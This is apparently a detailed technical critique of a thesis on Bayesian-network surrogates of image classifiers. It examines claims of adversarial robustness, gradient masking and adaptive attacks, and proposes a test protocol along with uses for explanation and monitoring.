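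The choice of original network matters more here than whether it is replaced with a surrogate. Under FGSM, apparently with the same budget, the small MNIST network's accuracy falls to 60.45%, while the larger network's falls only to 92.67%. Switching to the larger network would therefore improve accuracy under this attack by about 32 points, compared with about 3 from extracting a surrogate from the small one. The larger network's scores under PGD and DeepFool are surprisingly high for a network with no defences, so those attacks may have been weak.

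### Why a weaker classifier can lose fewer points

A classifier that labels every image "7" is right on about 10% of MNIST images both before and after an attack. Its accuracy doesn't drop, but that doesn't make it a robust digit classifier. Comparing accuracy drops also favors every surrogate with lower clean accuracy than its network, though to a lesser degree.

Let $b$ be a model's clean accuracy. Suppose that it keeps the right label on a share $k$ of the images it originally labelled correctly, and that the attack happens to turn a share $g$ of its original mistakes into correct labels. Its adversarial accuracy is then $bk + (1-b)g$, so it loses

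$$b(1-k) - (1-b)g$$

Two models with $k = 0.9$ and $g = 0.1$ resist the attack equally well, since each keeps 90% of its correct labels. If one has a clean accuracy of 99%, it loses $0.099 - 0.001 = 0.098$, or 9.8 points. If the other has a clean accuracy of 75%, it loses $0.075 - 0.025 = 0.050$, or 5 points. The less accurate model loses less because it has fewer correct labels to lose and more mistakes that an attack can correct by accident.

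Dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy removes part of this effect. On MNIST, the larger network retains 93.2% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and the best surrogate 90.8%. Under PGD they retain 92.4% and 93.8%, and under DeepFool 89.9% and 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, the network retains between 24% and 28%, and the best surrogate between 48% and 64%. Even if FGSM had corrected a tenth of the CIFAR-10 surrogate's original mistakes, the surrogate would still have kept over 42% of its correct labels. Low clean accuracy therefore can't explain the whole CIFAR-10 result, though it may well explain much of the surrogate's smaller advantage on MNIST.

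A better measure would use only the images that both models label correctly before the attack, and compare how many each model still labels correctly afterwards. This needs no new experiments if each model's predictions from the original ones were saved.

The fall in accuracy also says little about which model to use. Suppose a share $q$ of incoming images are attacked in the way these were. If the surrogate is $C$ points worse than the network on clean images and $G$ points better on attacked ones, it makes fewer mistakes overall only when

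$$q > \frac{C}{C + G}$$

For the best CIFAR-10 surrogate, $C$ is 18.02, so the surrogate is the better choice only if more than 48% of all images are attacked with PGD, 51% with DeepFool or 68% with FGSM. The thresholds in the first experiment are much lower, at 3% for MNIST and 28% for Fashion-MNIST, because the best surrogates there lose so little clean accuracy. The larger MNIST network has no threshold because it is more accurate than its surrogate on both clean and attacked images. These comparisons all assume that the attacker keeps targeting the network after the surrogate has replaced it.

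### The proposed explanation

Alshareef attributes the robustness to the surrogate's discrete nature and adds that the discretisation function "is not trivially differentiable". Only one of these reasons can account for the results.

Discretization could help because a small change to a feature has no effect unless it moves the feature into another interval. Suppose the values are evenly spread and each feature shifts by a tenth of an interval's width. About one shift in ten then crosses a boundary. If five features shift independently, all five stay in their intervals for $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of images, so the labels of those images can't change.

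An ordinary classifier also absorbs small changes, because its label stays the same as long as the highest score remains the highest. For the explanation to work, the intervals have to absorb more than the network's last layers do. Alshareef doesn't report how often the features of attacked images stay in their intervals. Some features must have changed interval, because in the experiments on detecting attacks, the Bayesian network gave attacked images different probabilities from clean ones.

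The projection, rather than the discretisation, might explain the surrogate's accuracy under attack. Before discretisation, the surrogate for the small MNIST network reduces a layer of 42 neurons to five directions, discarding any changes an attack makes in the other directions. Running the logistic regression proposed earlier on the attacked images would help separate the two effects. If it did as well as the surrogate, discretisation would not be needed to explain the result.

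The attacks in these experiments used the gradients of the original network, so the difficulty of differentiating the surrogate can't explain any of the figures above. That difficulty affects only direct attacks on the surrogate. Tiny shifts in a feature almost never change the interval it falls in, so the surrogate's gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM or PGD would have no direction to follow.

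Alshareef had also expected Bayesian inference to help because it uses a distribution over a model's parameters, whereas relying on a single estimate tends to make a model overconfident. But the surrogates use single estimates, one from each count in their tables. The thesis also mentions a model by Ritter and colleagues that resisted FGSM well on MNIST, but that model is a Bayesian neural network, so the result doesn't apply to the surrogates.

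In the results so far, adversarial accuracy rises with every increase in the surrogate's size, on every dataset and under every attack. They don't show the loss of robustness that Alshareef expects might come with size, as the surrogate behaves more like the original network. But much of the clean accuracy that a larger surrogate gains is lost under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, going from three features per layer to five adds 16.49 points on clean images but only 3.55 under FGSM.

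As expected, some surrogates must eventually lose accuracy under attack as they get closer to a perfect copy of their network. A perfect copy of the small MNIST network would score 60.45% under FGSM, so a surrogate that now scores 63.83% would have to lose 3.38 points to match it. For the larger MNIST network, a perfect copy would score 92.67%, so the best surrogate, now at 84.51%, would have to gain 8.16 points.

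## Judging whether the robustness is real

The surrogate shares the network's hidden layers, so Alshareef's transfer attacks test only how well a different last step classifies images tailored to fool the original one. Many last steps would do well on that test, including ones that are just as easy to fool by attacks aimed at them.

### What a transfer attack leaves open

Suppose the deepest chosen layer has two neurons, and the network predicts class A when $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. A second classifier uses the same activations but predicts A when $1.2\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2 > 0$. Two images of class A have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both classifiers label them correctly.

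For simplicity, suppose DeepFool changes the activations directly. It attacks the network by moving the two images just past (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), where the network mislabels both. The second classifier still labels the first image correctly, since $1.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ is positive, but not the second. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore 50%, compared with zero for the network.

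An attack aimed at the second classifier itself would fool it on both images. The shortest moves that do so have lengths 2.22 and 1.94, an average of 2.08, while fooling the network takes a move of 2.12 on each image. The second classifier looked much more robust than the network, but on average it is slightly easier to fool.

An adaptive attack is designed against the specific model under test, with full knowledge of how it works. The Liverpool experiments don't include one. Their transfer attacks test only how well the surrogate resists an attacker who has a copy of the network but doesn't know that the defender has replaced its last layers. A defender can rarely count on an attacker not knowing this.

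Judging by the reported figures, the attacks may have been fitted too closely to the network. PGD lowers both large networks' accuracy more than FGSM does, as one would expect, but FGSM lowers the accuracy of all eight of their surrogates more than PGD does. PGD repeatedly adjusts an image to the network's decision boundary, and much of that adjustment seems to have little effect on a model with a different boundary.

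FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes an MNIST image by at most 2.8 in $L_2$ and a CIFAR-10 image by at most 5.5. If PGD had an $L_2$ budget of 10, as in Alshareef's earlier experiments on the same networks, it could have produced every FGSM image. The best surrogates' accuracy against the worst perturbation within that budget is therefore no higher than their accuracy under FGSM, which is 84.51% on MNIST and 30.50% on CIFAR-10. The 87.32% and 39.07% reported for PGD are too high as estimates of robustness, and a properly aimed attack would probably lower both much further.

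### Separating the explanations

The surrogate's last step differs from the network's in three ways at once. It draws the boundaries between classes in different places, it ignores most directions in the activations, and it rounds the remaining ones to intervals. Alshareef credits the rounding, but any of the three could account for the results. A set of comparison models, each using the same hidden layers, can separate them:

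| Last step | New class boundaries? | Projection? | Intervals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own last layers | No | No | No |
| The network's own last layers, on activations rebuilt from the principal components | No | Yes | No |
| Nearest class average, on all activations | Yes | No | No |
| Logistic regression on the principal components | Yes | Yes | No |
| The surrogate's class table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

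The nearest-average classifier picks the class whose average activations are closest to the image's. Retraining the network's own last layer would be the more obvious comparison, but it might reproduce nearly the same boundaries in the small MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, where only one layer of weights follows the deepest chosen layer.

All five models should first classify the existing attacked images. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the network scores 19.80% and the best surrogate 39.07%. If the nearest-average classifier also scored around 39%, new boundaries alone could explain the surrogate's result. If that classifier stayed near 20% and logistic regression reached 39%, the projection would be the likely cause. The gain can be attributed to the intervals only if the class table clearly beats logistic regression on the same components. This comparison, too, should use only images that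 all the models label correctly before the attack.

The best CIFAR-10 surrogate also uses features from two earlier layers, which the attack may have disturbed less than the deepest one. The comparison models for that experiment should therefore use all three layers too. Otherwise a benefit of the earlier layers could look like a benefit of the table.

### Why a step function hides the gradient

The intervals make the surrogate's gradient zero almost everywhere, so a transfer attack is a natural choice. FGSM perturbs an image using the sign of the gradient, so running it directly on the surrogate would leave every image unchanged. For the best small MNIST surrogate, the measured adversarial accuracy would be 97.67%, the same as its clean accuracy.

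This is gradient masking, where a model lacks useful gradients for an attack to follow although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can cause it: steps that have no useful derivative, randomness at prediction time, and very deep computations whose gradients vanish or explode. The surrogate's intervals are a clear case of the first. Alshareef suggests that the surrogate is harder to attack because its discretisation is difficult to differentiate. This hinders attacks that follow gradients, but it gives no reason to think that an image must be changed more before the surrogate mislabels it.

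An attacker can get round the obstacle with a method that Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the real model forwards to see what label it gives. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the step with a smooth function of roughly the same shape. For an interval between cuts $a$ and $b$, a suitable replacement is

$$m(\lambda) = \sigma\Big(\frac{\lambda - a}{\tau}\Big) - \sigma\Big(\frac{\lambda - b}{\tau}\Big)$$

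which is close to 1 well inside the interval and close to 0 well outside it. The number $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is, and for the two end intervals the missing cut is at minus or plus infinity. The softened class probabilities are an average over the rows of the table:

$$\tilde P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\prod_i m_{c_i}\big(\lambda_i(x)\big)$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for image $x$, and $m_{c_i}$ is the smooth function for the interval that row $c$ gives to that feature. Everything before this step consists of ordinary network layers and a projection, which software can already differentiate.

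In the earlier two-feature table, for example, an input with feature values −0.1 and −3 falls in the row where class A has probability 0.95, and the exact table has zero slope there. With $\tau = 0.5$, the softened probability of A falls by about 0.37 per unit of feature 1 but by only 0.001 per unit of feature 2. The attacker now knows to raise feature 1, and an increase of 0.1 changes the label to B.

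The forward pass should still use the exact table, because Athalye and colleagues found that smoothing both passes made their attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another. The attack may also need more steps than usual because the approximate gradients are slightly wrong.

Even without this method, missing gradients offer little protection. Goodfellow (2017) describes in lecture slides how an attacker can train a differentiable substitute to imitate a target that may have no gradient, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images on the target. An attacker who has the surrogate's class table can do better, because the table shows which combinations of intervals lead to a wrong label.

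### The case of thermometer encoding

Researchers have tried discretisation as a defence before. Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each level the value has passed. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so many small changes to a pixel have no effect.

At the 2018 ICLR conference, Buckman and colleagues reported impressive results against the strongest attack then known that uses full access to the model. They raised the best accuracy under this attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The Liverpool experiments did not include an attacker with full access.

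Within months, Athalye and colleagues had used a better attack to reduce the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 classifier to 0%, with changes of at most 0.031 per colour value. The two results are for somewhat different models, since the 0% is for the encoding alone and Buckman and colleagues also proposed combining it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy with the same limit on changes.

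Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's inventors had set for the attacker.

The Liverpool surrogates apply their step functions near the output instead of at the pixels. This probably makes them easier to attack than thermometer encoding, since only one operation near the end needs a smooth replacement. They also have no adversarial training to keep them robust once that replacement is made. A surrogate might still be somewhat more robust than its network under an adaptive attack, for example because the projection removes directions that an attacker could otherwise use, but the results with thermometer encoding are a good reason to expect only a small advantage.

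### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness. Here they are with the corresponding Liverpool results:

| Warning sign | Liverpool results |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones | No for the two large networks, yes for all eight of their surrogates (FGSM compared with PGD) |
| Attacks without gradients do more damage than attacks with them | No data |
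| An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some images correctly labelled | Yes: after DeepFool, the networks still label 89.39% of MNIST and 22.95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly |
| Random search finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss | No data |
| A larger budget doesn't do more damage | No data, because each attack has a single budget |

The signs are meant for attacks aimed directly at the model under test, so the surrogates' result in the first row mainly shows poor transfer. The DeepFool result is more worrying. DeepFool has no limit on perturbation size and should keep going until the label changes, yet it failed on about nine in ten MNIST images against an ordinary network with no defences. Perhaps it ran out of iterations, or later rounding of the pixel values pushed images back over the decision boundary.

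The PGD results also look odd, but they need a comparison with networks attacked under known budgets. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, attacked ordinary undefended networks with 40 steps of PGD in $L_\infty$. In the following table, the third column converts every budget to the largest possible $L_2$ change:

| Dataset | Undefended network | Largest $L_2$ change | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
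|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Alshareef | 10, if the earlier setting applies | 99.38% | 91.87% |
| MNIST | Feng and colleagues | 8.4 | 99.34% | 1.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Alshareef | 10, if the earlier setting applies | 81.04% | 19.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feng and colleagues | 1.7 | 93.46% | 4.74% |

The difference in architectures can hardly explain a gap of 90 points on MNIST. A typical MNIST digit has an $L_2$ norm of about 9, so a budget of 10 is enough to erase it and leave a black square, which no classifier can recognise as the original digit. Either the budget in this experiment was much smaller than 10, or the attack used only a small part of it. For instance, twenty steps of length 0.1 can't move an image further than 2, whatever the budget.

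A different pixel scale is an unlikely explanation. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, an FGSM step of 0.1 would be far too small to reduce the small MNIST network's accuracy from 97.78% to 60.45%, and an $L_2$ change of 10 would be too small to cause the collapse on CIFAR-10.

The FGSM results are more plausible. On Fashion-MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Alshareef's network scored 45.13%, and a comparable network of Feng and colleagues scored 34.73%. But 40 steps of PGD with the same budget reduced the Feng network's score to 8.02%. Alshareef tested the Fashion-MNIST surrogates only with FGSM, so their lead of less than three points was measured under an attack that misses many of the network's weaknesses.

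Another possible cause is a common programming error. Many attack programs apply softmax when they compute the loss, so if the network already ends with a softmax layer, softmax is applied twice. Suppose the network gives one of ten labels a probability of practically 1. The second softmax turns this into $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, but the first softmax barely responds to small changes in its input, so the gradient that reaches the attack is close to zero. Alshareef's networks end with a softmax layer. That doesn't show that the attacks contained this error, but anyone repeating them should check.

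### Evaluation practice since 2018

Any of the five signs is a reason to distrust a defence's results, but the absence of all five doesn't prove the defence sound. It has become common to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every case of gradient masking. They studied defences that add random noise to a network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

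The accepted standard is stricter. According to Feng and colleagues, a model counts as robust only if it resists perturbations from any method within the agreed limits. They recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, when PGD fails, and also attacks designed for the particular model. For a surrogate, these model-specific attacks matter more. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, so an exact class table would defeat them even if it weren't robust.

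According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training is the only approach whose measured robustness at the usual perturbation sizes has lasted through nearly a decade of attacks. Methods with mathematical guarantees cover much smaller perturbations. Work from 2025 on models related to the surrogates at least partly follows the stricter standard. Chen and Zhao, for example, gave their attackers full knowledge of the attribute recogniser in their probabilistic circuits. Surviving only a transfer attack would no longer persuade many specialists that a new defence works.

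### Does Bayesian inference bring robustness?

Alshareef's other reason for expecting robustness was Bayesian inference. Bortolussi and colleagues develop a serious, detailed theoretical argument of this kind for Bayesian neural networks.

Images of real objects occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. As a simple example, suppose inputs have two coordinates and all real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. The function $f(x) = x_1 + v\,x_2$ then fits data generated by $x_1$ equally well for every value of $v$. If ordinary training ends with $v = 3$, an attacker can move an input off this line by shifting $x_2$ by 0.5, which changes the output by 1.5. Bayesian averaging over $v$, with a prior symmetric around zero, gives $f(x) = x_1$, so the attack has no effect.

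Bortolussi and colleagues prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks. With normally distributed priors on the weights, such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard model for distributions over functions. In the simplest case, its average prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs, $\sum_i \alpha_i\,g(x \cdot x_i)$. Its slope in a direction $u$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(u \cdot x_i)$$

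If all the data lie in a subspace and $u$ is at right angles to it, every $u \cdot x_i$ is zero, and so is the slope along $u$. If the network also fits the data perfectly, the loss has no slope along the subspace either, so a gradient attack starting from a real data point has no gradient to follow.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice because real networks have finite width, images don't form a flat subspace, and software can only approximate the average over all plausible weights. The theorem also applies only to slopes at points on the subspace. An attack that begins with a random step leaves the subspace immediately, and in Bortolussi and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the slope away from the data is not zero. They acknowledge that they prove protection only against gradient-based attacks.

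Their experiments nevertheless appear to support the theory. In the preprint, Bortolussi and colleagues report results for MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The network trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and withstood PGD on 33.4% of images. A Bayesian version using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling weights from the posterior, withstood it on 86.4%, although its clean accuracy was only 91.4%. A version using variational inference, a faster method that fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, withstood PGD on 50.8% of images. The Bayesian networks also did better against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model with slightly different inputs.

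Feng and colleagues examined the code behind two earlier versions of this work and found errors that had weakened the attacks. The programs applied softmax twice, and very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues obtained very different results on MNIST:

| Bayesian method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
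|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The programs also averaged the gradients of the individual sampled networks, when they should have computed the gradient for the averaged prediction. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The loss is $-\log p$, whose gradient contains the factor $1/p$. Averaging the gradients therefore weights changes in the second network's probability 90 times as heavily as changes in the first's, although the second network already misclassifies the input. The gradient for the averaged prediction weights changes in the two probabilities equally, so the attack can concentrate on the network that still classifies the input correctly.

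Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian neural networks with four methods. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, PGD reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from 99.26% to 0.57%, and that of the ordinary version to 1.10%. They found no significant difference at smaller values of $\varepsilon$ either.

The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues is dated April 2025, but the journal accepted it in March 2024, and it doesn't cite or answer Feng and colleagues. Its experiments still average gradients over sampled networks. The ZOO results are new evidence, but ZOO can also fail when slopes are very small, so they don't outweigh successful attacks on similar models. The theorem may well be correct in its infinite limit, which Feng and colleagues don't dispute. For networks people can actually train, Feng and colleagues have the stronger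 evidence, because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, and an attack can fail simply because it was a poor one.

Neither side's results carry over directly to a Liverpool surrogate. The theorem depends on averaging many networks whose gradients cancel, but a surrogate takes its features from one network with fixed weights. Feng and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, which would have no effect on an exact class table.

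Bayesian inference over the surrogate's class table wouldn't make its predictions more robust in rows that contain data. With a uniform prior on each row, averaging over the posterior amounts to adding a pseudocount of 1, which can change the surrogate's confidence but not the label it predicts in those rows.

### A test protocol

The first test should be an adaptive attack on the hidden layers and the class table together. The tester uses the softened table for gradients and the exact one for labels, tries several values of $\tau$, and starts from several random points near each image. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long their attacks took to settle. Pushing the features towards a nearby row with a wrong label is also worth trying. Empty rows are convenient targets because the surrogate has no data there.

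Before trusting the results, the tester should run the same attack code on the original network, without the table. An undefended network should lose nearly all its accuracy at the usual $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing. An image should count as correctly labelled only if the surrogate classifies it correctly under every attack, including the transfer attacks already available.

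The next step is an attack that needs no gradients. A good option starts from an image that the model classifies differently from the original and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping the label wrong. ZOO is a poor choice here because it compares the model's outputs at two nearly identical inputs, and on a step function these are usually equal. Random search is also useful. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more samples around an image, which is practical for a few hundred images on networks this small. If the first attack or random search succeeds where the adaptive attack failed, the adaptive attack is still too weak.

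The tester then repeats the attacks with increasing $\varepsilon$ until accuracy collapses. With pixels from 0 to 1 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The surrogate must then give every image the same label, so its true adversarial accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can't exceed 10%. A measured accuracy of 40% at that budget would show that the attack is faulty. Plotting accuracy against $\varepsilon$ is also more informative than testing a single budget, because a surrogate may be more accurate than its network at one budget and less accurate at another.

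The next step is to test the comparison models, each under its own adaptive attack with the same budgets. If logistic regression on the same components is as robust as the class table, the intervals add no robustness. If the surrogate is intended for use as a robust classifier, the comparison should also include an adversarially trained network, since that is what people would otherwise use.

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robustness, so the last step is to look for guarantees. The hidden layers followed by the projection form an ordinary neural network, so a general verification tool can bound how far each feature can move within a pixel budget. The tester then checks every row of the class table that those bounds allow. In the two-feature table, suppose an image's features can range from −2.5 to −1.5 and from −1 to 1. Those bounds allow two rows, and both predict A, so no attack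 within the budget can change the image's label, even though the second feature may cross its cut. If the first feature could range from −0.6 to 0.4, the image might also reach a row that predicts B, and the test would be inconclusive.

The bounds may be loose, particularly in larger networks, and treating the features separately can include combinations that no image produces. The share of test images with a proven correct label is therefore only a lower limit on adversarial accuracy. The share still classified correctly under every attack tried is an upper limit. Limits of 15% and 20% would establish the surrogate's robustness fairly precisely. If the limits are 0% and 40%, none of the apparent robustness is proven, and a better attack might remove it.

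## Using the extracted network to explain, monitor and test

Berthier and colleagues originally proposed the Bayesian network for explaining, monitoring and testing the neural network. Resistance to attack was a late addition to the Liverpool work. The three original uses depend on how accurately the Bayesian network describes the neural network.

### Asking questions in both directions

Berthier and colleagues call a question from features to labels causal reasoning, and one from labels to features evidential reasoning. In the earlier example with two features and 100 inputs, 47 of the 50 inputs in class A had feature 1 in interval 0, so a direct count gives

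$$P(\text{feature 1} = 0 \mid A) = 47/50 = 0.94$$

The Bayesian network treats the two features as independent and gives about 0.89 instead. The builder already has every training image's intervals and label, so counting is easier and more accurate for simple questions. The Bayesian network is useful when a question involves so many features that hardly any images match it. Its answer then depends mostly on the independence assumptions, and there is little data to check it.

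Neither kind of query is causal in the sense of showing what would happen if someone changed a feature. To find that out, one can change the feature inside the original network. If $h$ is a layer's activations and $u_j$ the direction of a principal component, the tester replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + t\,u_j$$

and runs the remaining layers. This moves feature $j$ by $t$ and leaves the layer's other features alone, because the directions are at right angles. If the labels change as the Bayesian network predicts, its explanation has some support. Berthier and colleagues report no experiment with either kind of query, and Alshareef leaves the use of the surrogate for explanation to future work.

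### Weights from changed labels

Alshareef does try to measure how much each feature matters. One method turns the label-change counts mentioned earlier into weights. If $s(x)$ is the surrogate's label for image $x$ and $s_f(x)$ its label after feature $f$ has moved into a neighbouring interval, the raw weight is

$$W_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[s(x) \neq s_f(x)\big]$$

Dividing by the sum over all features makes the weights add up to 1. The experiment used the two larger networks, with two features from each of three layers, five intervals per feature, and every feature as a parent of the class node:

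| Feature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer, component 1 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| First pooling layer, component 2 | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| Second pooling layer, component 1 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Second pooling layer, component 2 | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| Dense layer, component 1 | 0.247 | 0.204 |
| Dense layer, component 2 | 0.189 | 0.208 |

If all features had equal weight, each weight would be 0.167. On MNIST, the most important feature changes almost four times as many labels as the least important. On CIFAR-10, the weights are much closer together.

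These weights describe the surrogate, which may behave differently from the original network. A CIFAR-10 surrogate of nearly the same size, with four intervals instead of five, labels only 49% of clean images correctly. The weights also depend on how the builder draws the graph, because a feature that isn't a parent of the class node always gets a weight of zero.

The class table here has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ rows, and moving one feature while holding the other five fixed can also lead to an empty row, whose combination of values never occurred in training. Some of the counted changes may therefore reflect missing data, and a builder should count those separately. Making the same shift in the original network's activations would avoid the class table.

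### Weights from probability distances

The other method, from the 2022 paper by Alshareef and colleagues, needs no class node. The software computes the Bayesian network's probability for each training image's combination of intervals. It then moves one feature into a neighbouring interval for every image, recomputes the probabilities, and measures the distance between the two lists of probabilities. A larger distance gives the feature a larger weight.

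A feature scores highly if moving it turns common combinations into rare ones, or the reverse. This happens when the feature is closely tied to the others, whether or not it affects the label. For example, an image's overall brightness could be tied to many hidden features and still be irrelevant to which digit the image shows. Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't relate the features to the network's decisions.

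The weights also depend heavily on the formula. In an MNIST example with six features, the correlation distance ranges from 0.142 to 0.448. The 2022 paper converts these distances to weights with softmax, which gives 0.141 to 0.192. The formula in the thesis divides each distance by the total, which would give 0.079 to 0.248, although the example there repeats the softmax figures. Softmax is a poor choice here because its weights depend on the units of the distances. The $L_1$ distances in the same example run from 150 to 360, so softmax would give practically all the weight to one feature. The mean squared errors are around 0.000002, so it would make all six weights equal.

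To choose among ten distances, Alshareef looks for one that ranks the features in the same order as the changed labels do. In one example, five distances do this: the $L_2$ distance, the mean squared error, its square root, the correlation distance and a measure called anti-fit. All but the correlation distance are computed from the same sum of squared differences, so those four always rank the features identically, and there is less agreement than it seems. If the changed labels are the standard for judging the distances, it would be simpler to use the changed labels directly.

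### Can a person read the result?

Berthier and colleagues hold that hidden features carry more meaning than single neurons, which would make a network built from those features easier to read. Alshareef adds that a Bayesian network is transparent because it is compact, its parts can be examined separately, and it has a clear procedure for producing an output. There is also some visual evidence, though Berthier and colleagues compared only a few images by eye. When they altered images of digits to move a chosen feature, the changes seemed concentrated in particular places, while an image from an earlier search aimed at single neurons had changes scattered over many pixels.

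A transparent graph doesn't help much if nobody knows what its nodes mean. Someone can look up that an image's first dense component is in interval 3 and its second in interval 0, and that most training images with this combination are 7s, but this doesn't explain what about the image makes it a 7. Each principal component mixes all the neurons in its layer, and its sign is arbitrary, so "high" and "low" could be swapped without changing the model.

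The size of the class table is also a problem. The most accurate surrogate for the small MNIST network has 3,125 rows with ten probabilities each. The version with 125 rows might be short enough to read, but its clean accuracy is about 15 percentage points lower. For now, a person can trace how a Liverpool surrogate reaches a label, which is useful for debugging, but the trace doesn't explain the label in terms of anything visible in the image.

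Naming the nodes would take a separate study. One person could look at training images from each interval of a feature and propose a description, such as "strokes lean to the left". A second person would then use the description to sort new images into intervals. With five equally common intervals, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so someone using a good description should be right much more often. The researcher would also edit some images, such as by gradually slanting the digits, and check that the feature changes as expected while the others change little. Many principal components would probably fail these tests, because a direction of large variance can combine several visible properties. The researcher could then try sparse features or concepts that people have already labelled.

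### Monitoring a network in service

The simplest monitor is the zero-probability rule described earlier, which Berthier and colleagues propose but don't test. If the features have outer intervals, the rule flags any image with a feature outside its training range. For nine features, a program could do this without a Bayesian network by storing nine minimums and nine maximums. The network is worth using only if it also catches unusual combinations of ordinary values, without too many false alarms.

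The range check is thus the natural baseline. Berthier and colleagues cite similar earlier monitors that store which neurons were switched on, the range of values each neuron took, or how far an input lies from the centre of its class. They don't compare their rule with any of these.

Their other proposal is to look for gradual changes in the data. The builder keeps the graph and the intervals, fills a second set of tables from images collected in service, and compares them with the training tables. A large difference suggests that the network is working in conditions it wasn't trained for. Berthier and colleagues don't say how large a difference should raise an alarm.

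Chance differences can be large. With three parents of five intervals each, a table has 125 rows, so 1,000 images from service give an average of eight per row. If the true value of an entry is 0.5, its standard error with eight images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18$$

A change from 0.5 to 0.7 would not be evidence of a real shift. It is better to compute one overall difference, giving more weight to rows with more images, and repeat this for many batches of 1,000 ordinary held-out images. The monitor can raise an alarm when the difference for a batch from service is larger than for 99% of the ordinary batches. Even a real shift may be harmless. If a digit classifier starts receiving more 1s than usual, the tables will change, but its accuracy may go up.

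### The experiment with six attacks

Alshareef and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian network's probabilities change when someone attacks the original network. They used the two larger networks, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three features from each of three layers. They altered all 10,000 test images in each dataset with six attacks: FGSM, two versions of PGD, DeepFool, and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that puts a wrong label ahead by a chosen margin.

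They computed the Bayesian network's probability for every clean image and every altered one, then measured the distance between the two lists of 10,000 probabilities. They repeated this with three ways of extracting the features, dividing each feature into five or ten equal-width or equal-count intervals.

In the main results, all the distances showed a shift under every attack except, in some cases, Carlini and Wagner's. That attack makes small changes, which may leave most features in their original intervals, but DeepFool's changes are also small and the distances did show a shift. The choice of intervals affected the results, while the method of extracting the features made no noticeable difference.

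Alshareef and colleagues conclude that these distances can detect a shift, and describe the method as a useful addition to the tools for detecting adversarial examples. However, the experiment gives one number for 10,000 images together, so it doesn't show that the Bayesian network can pick out a single altered image. A monitor has to do that if an attacker sends one altered image among thousands of ordinary ones.

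Even as a test on whole sets, the experiment has a weakness, because distances such as $L_2$ compare the lists of probabilities entry by entry. If the altered images are in the same order as the clean ones, as they normally would be, each altered image is compared with its own original. Suppose two clean images have probabilities 0.01 and 0.03, and after the attack they have 0.03 and 0.01. The two sets of probabilities are identical, but the $L_2$ distance is 0.028. A deployed monitor wouldn't have the clean originals, so it couldn't compute this distance. It could compare the overall distribution of probabilities in two separate batches, but the experiment doesn't report that comparison.

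The experiment also lacks a comparison with harmless changes. Random noise of the same size might shift the probabilities just as much. If so, the distance would be a sign of noise in general.

Testing a detector for single images would need no new attacks. One would rank all the clean and altered images by probability and compute how often an altered image ranks below a clean one. This measure was 0.85 and 0.93 for the automata and altered film reviews described earlier. The ranking would also show whether attacks always lower the probabilities, as the monitor requires, or sometimes raise them.

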